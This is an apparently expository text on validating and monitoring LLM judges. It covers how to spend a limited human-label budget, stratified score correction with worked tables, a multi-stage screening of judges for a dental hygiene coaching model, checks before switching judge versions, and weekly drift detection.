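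*Poli-Bias* (2026) used a stricter procedure. The researchers revised the judge's prompt at most twice, using 20 pairs of responses, and set aside another 179 pairs. They scored those 179 pairs once, after finalising the prompt. However, the people who labelled them had seen an earlier judge's assessment, so the labels were not blind, though they were separate from the tuning set.

If the team changes the prompt again because of a poor validation result, the validation answers become tuning answers, and the team needs new labels for validation. It should also rerun the judge on the old tuning answers, because *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a revision that fixes known mistakes can introduce others on cases the judge used to handle well.

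### Spending 300 labels

Suppose the team in the running example will use its system only if at least 65% of the answers are correct. The judge marks 66% as correct, with an ordinary margin of error of 0.9 points, so the system appears to pass. The team can get human labels for 300 answers. If two reviewers each spend five minutes on every answer, this takes 50 hours in total, plus time to settle disagreements.

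| Use | Labels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning the prompt, on answers from a pilot run | 50 | About 20 incorrect answers are enough to expose unclear criteria |
| Random sample of the 10,000 answers | 200 | It includes every common kind of error in its true proportion |
| Extra answers on which the judges disagree | 50 | These answers are the hardest to predict from the verdicts |

After tuning, the team freezes the prompt and runs a panel of three judges with the error rates from the running example and an error correlation of 0.391. The next table shows a typical result. The team estimates the number of correct answers in each group by multiplying the group's size by the share of its labelled answers that are correct.

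| Panel's verdicts | Answers | Random labels | Extra labels | Correct by human label | Estimated correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 5,310 | 106 | 0 | 95 of 106 | 4,759 |
| Judges disagree | 2,521 | 50 | 50 | 39 of 100 | 983 |
| All three fail | 2,169 | 44 | 0 | 5 of 44 | 246 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 139 of 250 | 5,988 |

The corrected score is 59.9%, with a 95% interval from 55.5% to 64.3%. The audit reverses the decision because this whole interval is below the required 65%, whereas the raw score's was entirely above it. The team would have got 56% if it had not weighted the groups by size.

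The team can also use the random labels to check the panel. The three judges were unanimous on 150 of the labelled answers, and 16 of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, which implies about 800 such mistakes in the full set. The three judges provide only about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so the team should not treat a unanimous verdict as settled.

Other splits would give similar precision. If all 300 labels went to a random sample, the margin of error would be 4.1 points instead of 4.4, but the team would have none left for tuning. With 50 labels for tuning and 250 for a random sample, the margin would be 4.5 points. The extra disputed answers are therefore useful mainly because they let the team read twice as many of the cases on which its judges disagree. Using those 50 labels on unanimous passes instead would raise the margin to 4.7 points.

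The same budget would not be enough if the requirement were closer to the estimate. At 62%, for example, the interval would contain the requirement and the audit would stop at step 6. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,200 validation labels.

### Screening judges for a dental hygiene coach

An audit without the human steps can still remove weak judges and expose faults. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tried this with an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on three amounts of data each and collected 1,200 responses to 200 practice scenarios. Five judges scored every response on seven qualities, including correctness, safety and hallucination. Three judges ran locally on the researchers' own hardware, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were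 commercial services.

| Stage | Result | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose what to measure | Two proposed measures of clinical accuracy overlapped | One of the two measures |
| 2. Check the raw scores | Some were missing, off the scale or constant | No judge |
| 3. Compare local and commercial judges | One local judge differed on most qualities | The judge Granite-4.2-30B |
| 4. Look for favouritism | No judge met the criterion for it | No judge |
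| 5. Compare the two coaches | No quality clearly separated them | Neither coach |
| 6. Compare the judges with experts | Planned but not done | Nothing |

The second stage revealed several faults that average scores would have hidden. Gemma-4-31B-it omitted at least one score on 10% of responses, and the same scores were missing when it was rerun. Qwen3.8-27B gave 8% of its scores as values between the permitted levels. In four of the six sets, GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions.

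The researchers also found that 35 of the Qwen coach's responses had reached the length limit, nearly all because they ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. Most judges scored these responses much lower for relevance, but Granite-4.2-30B gave them 0.98, almost the same as it gave ordinary responses. GPT-6.1 Sol scored them slightly higher than ordinary responses for completeness.

In the third stage, a local judge passed on a quality if its rank correlation with the commercial judges was not detectably lower than the baseline, which was their correlation with each other. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma each passed on six of the seven qualities, and Granite-4.2-30B passed on one. This test is lenient. The baseline for safety was only 0.34, so matching it shows little. Noisy data also make a pass more likely, because they widen the interval for the difference, and a wide interval is more likely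 to include zero. Gemma passed on relevance although its correlation was 0.16 below the baseline.

The fourth stage tested whether judges favoured a coach from their own model family, and whether Claude favoured coaches trained on Claude's text. It found no evidence of either, but DeShong and colleagues note that the check had limited power to detect favouritism.

In the fifth stage, the Granite coach had the better average in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and quality, or in 26 when the truncated responses were excluded. Few of these differences were larger than chance could explain, and none met the researchers' rule for agreement between judges. The researchers chose the Granite coach for expert review partly because none of its responses was truncated. They chose Qwen3.8-27B as the judge because its scores were closest to those of the commercial judges.

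No expert had graded any response, so no judge had been shown to be accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged hallucinations in 121 of the 400 responses from the fully trained coaches, including 39 in which the other four judges flagged none. Those 39 could be false alarms or real hallucinations that the other judges missed. Claude had written both the training examples and the reference answers, and no expert had checked them, so a coach could score highly for correctness just by learning to repeat Claude's mistakes.

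The researchers plan to include the 39 responses in the expert review. They would also need a random sample, because reviewing those responses alone cannot reveal hallucinations that all five judges missed.

### Why a new judge version needs validation

Teams often replace a judge when a newer or larger model comes out. Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of upgrade, using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They used three sets of comparisons (LLMBar, PandaLM and Chatbot Arena) and one set of graded technical answers (Judge's Verdict). The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges were right, and the best result from any judge.

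| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a reliable gain, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, it raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before, and accuracy on the three sets of comparisons never differed by more than 2.2 points between successive releases. M2.7, the newest, changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places, the highest rate among the four releases.

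A new version of the judge needs to be checked before it replaces the old one, even if its accuracy is similar. Suppose an update to the judge in the running example raises its sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.95 and lowers its specificity from 0.7 to 0.6. The share of answers it grades correctly barely changes, from 82% to 81%. But the reported score rises from 66% to 73% on the same answers, and a correction based on the old error rates would give 72%.

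The team can validate the new version without new human labels if the system under test has not changed and nobody has used the existing labels for tuning. To do this, they run the new version on the 250 validation answers that people have already labelled and recalculate the correction.

Zhang and Yang propose a similar test for judges that give numerical scores. The old and new versions of the judge score a fixed set of items of known quality, which takes about 200 requests. Evaluators then ask three questions in order.

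| Question | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new version still tell good items from flawed ones? | Over half of its scores are identical, or the two groups differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations | Do not use it |
| Has the ranking changed? | The two versions' rankings differ more than repeated runs of either version do | Rescore everything or keep the old version |
| Has only the general level moved? | More than 10% of items cross the pass mark | Adjust the new scores |

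The order matters because adding or subtracting a constant can correct only a change in a grader's overall strictness. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of research proposals, but more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. Any constant adjustment would widen the gap between the two graders on one of these groups.

Zhang and Yang set their thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tested them on a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The fixed items correctly showed that the new version was stricter, but they understated the size of the change. 12.5% of them crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% of a larger set of proposals. After the scores were adjusted, 19% of those proposals still crossed it.

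### Watching for change with unlabelled items

Providers can update a judge without notice, and the system under test and its users' questions also change. To detect these changes, the team can set aside 500 of its saved answers and their questions, and compare three pass rates every week. The table shows how each kind of change affects these rates if it happens alone.

| What changed | Saved answers, graded again | Same questions, answered and graded again | New questions |
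|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Shifts | Shifts | Shifts |
| The system under test | Stable | Shifts | Shifts |
| The users' questions | Stable | Stable | Shifts |

Saved answers also give the most sensitive test of the judge. In one of Ayyagari's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts between runs. If a judge randomly changes that share of its verdicts, a shift of about 2 percentage points in the pass rate on 500 saved answers is more than chance would usually produce. With a different set of 500 answers each week, the shift would have to be about 6 points, because the answers would vary too.

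The pass rate can stay the same even when the judge's accuracy changes. If the judge's sensitivity fell to 0.85 and its specificity to 0.625, it would still pass 66% of the answers in the running example, but it would misgrade 24% of them instead of 18%. The team should therefore also track how many individual verdicts change and how often the judge disagrees with the rest of the panel.

Frequent checks need a statistical test designed for continuous checking. In simulations for *Who Drifted*, such a test raised a false alarm in only 3% of runs in which nothing had changed, while repeating an ordinary 5% significance test after every new result did so in 75%. With 200 human-labelled answers, one of which was regraded for every five new items, the continuous test detected a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. With 50 labelled answers and one regraded for every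 20 new items, it detected the switch in only four.

Kong and colleagues rely more on people. Each week during a five-week trial, at least three reviewers labelled about 300 of Netflix's recommendation messages, with extra weight on newly added titles. The system raises an alert if the judge's rate of agreement with the majority label is more than two standard deviations below the average reviewer's. This allows for weeks when the messages are hard to judge, but a standard deviation from three reviewers is very imprecise, and careless reviewers make the test easier for the judge to pass. The judge never triggered an alert during the trial, so the team has not yet tested its response to one on the live service.

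If the share of messages that pass at the first attempt falls and stays lower, Kong and colleagues also treat this as a sign that the model writing them has got worse. A stricter judge would lower the share too, so the team would have to regrade some saved messages to tell the two causes apart.

After an alarm, people need to label a new random sample, because the judge's verdicts cannot show whether it is still right. A higher pass rate on new questions could mean better answers, easier questions or a topic on which the judge is too lenient. *PromptOps* calls a loss of agreement with people "judge drift", which can occur even when only the cases change. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, the researchers labelled an additional sample when they replaced Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 5.5 among the models under test, although the judge stayed the same.

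A new sample of 100 labels can confirm a large change, but correcting the score to within about 5 points would take at least 200 labels. If the team then uses the saved answers to revise the judge's prompt, it should replace those answers, because the prompt has now been tuned on them.
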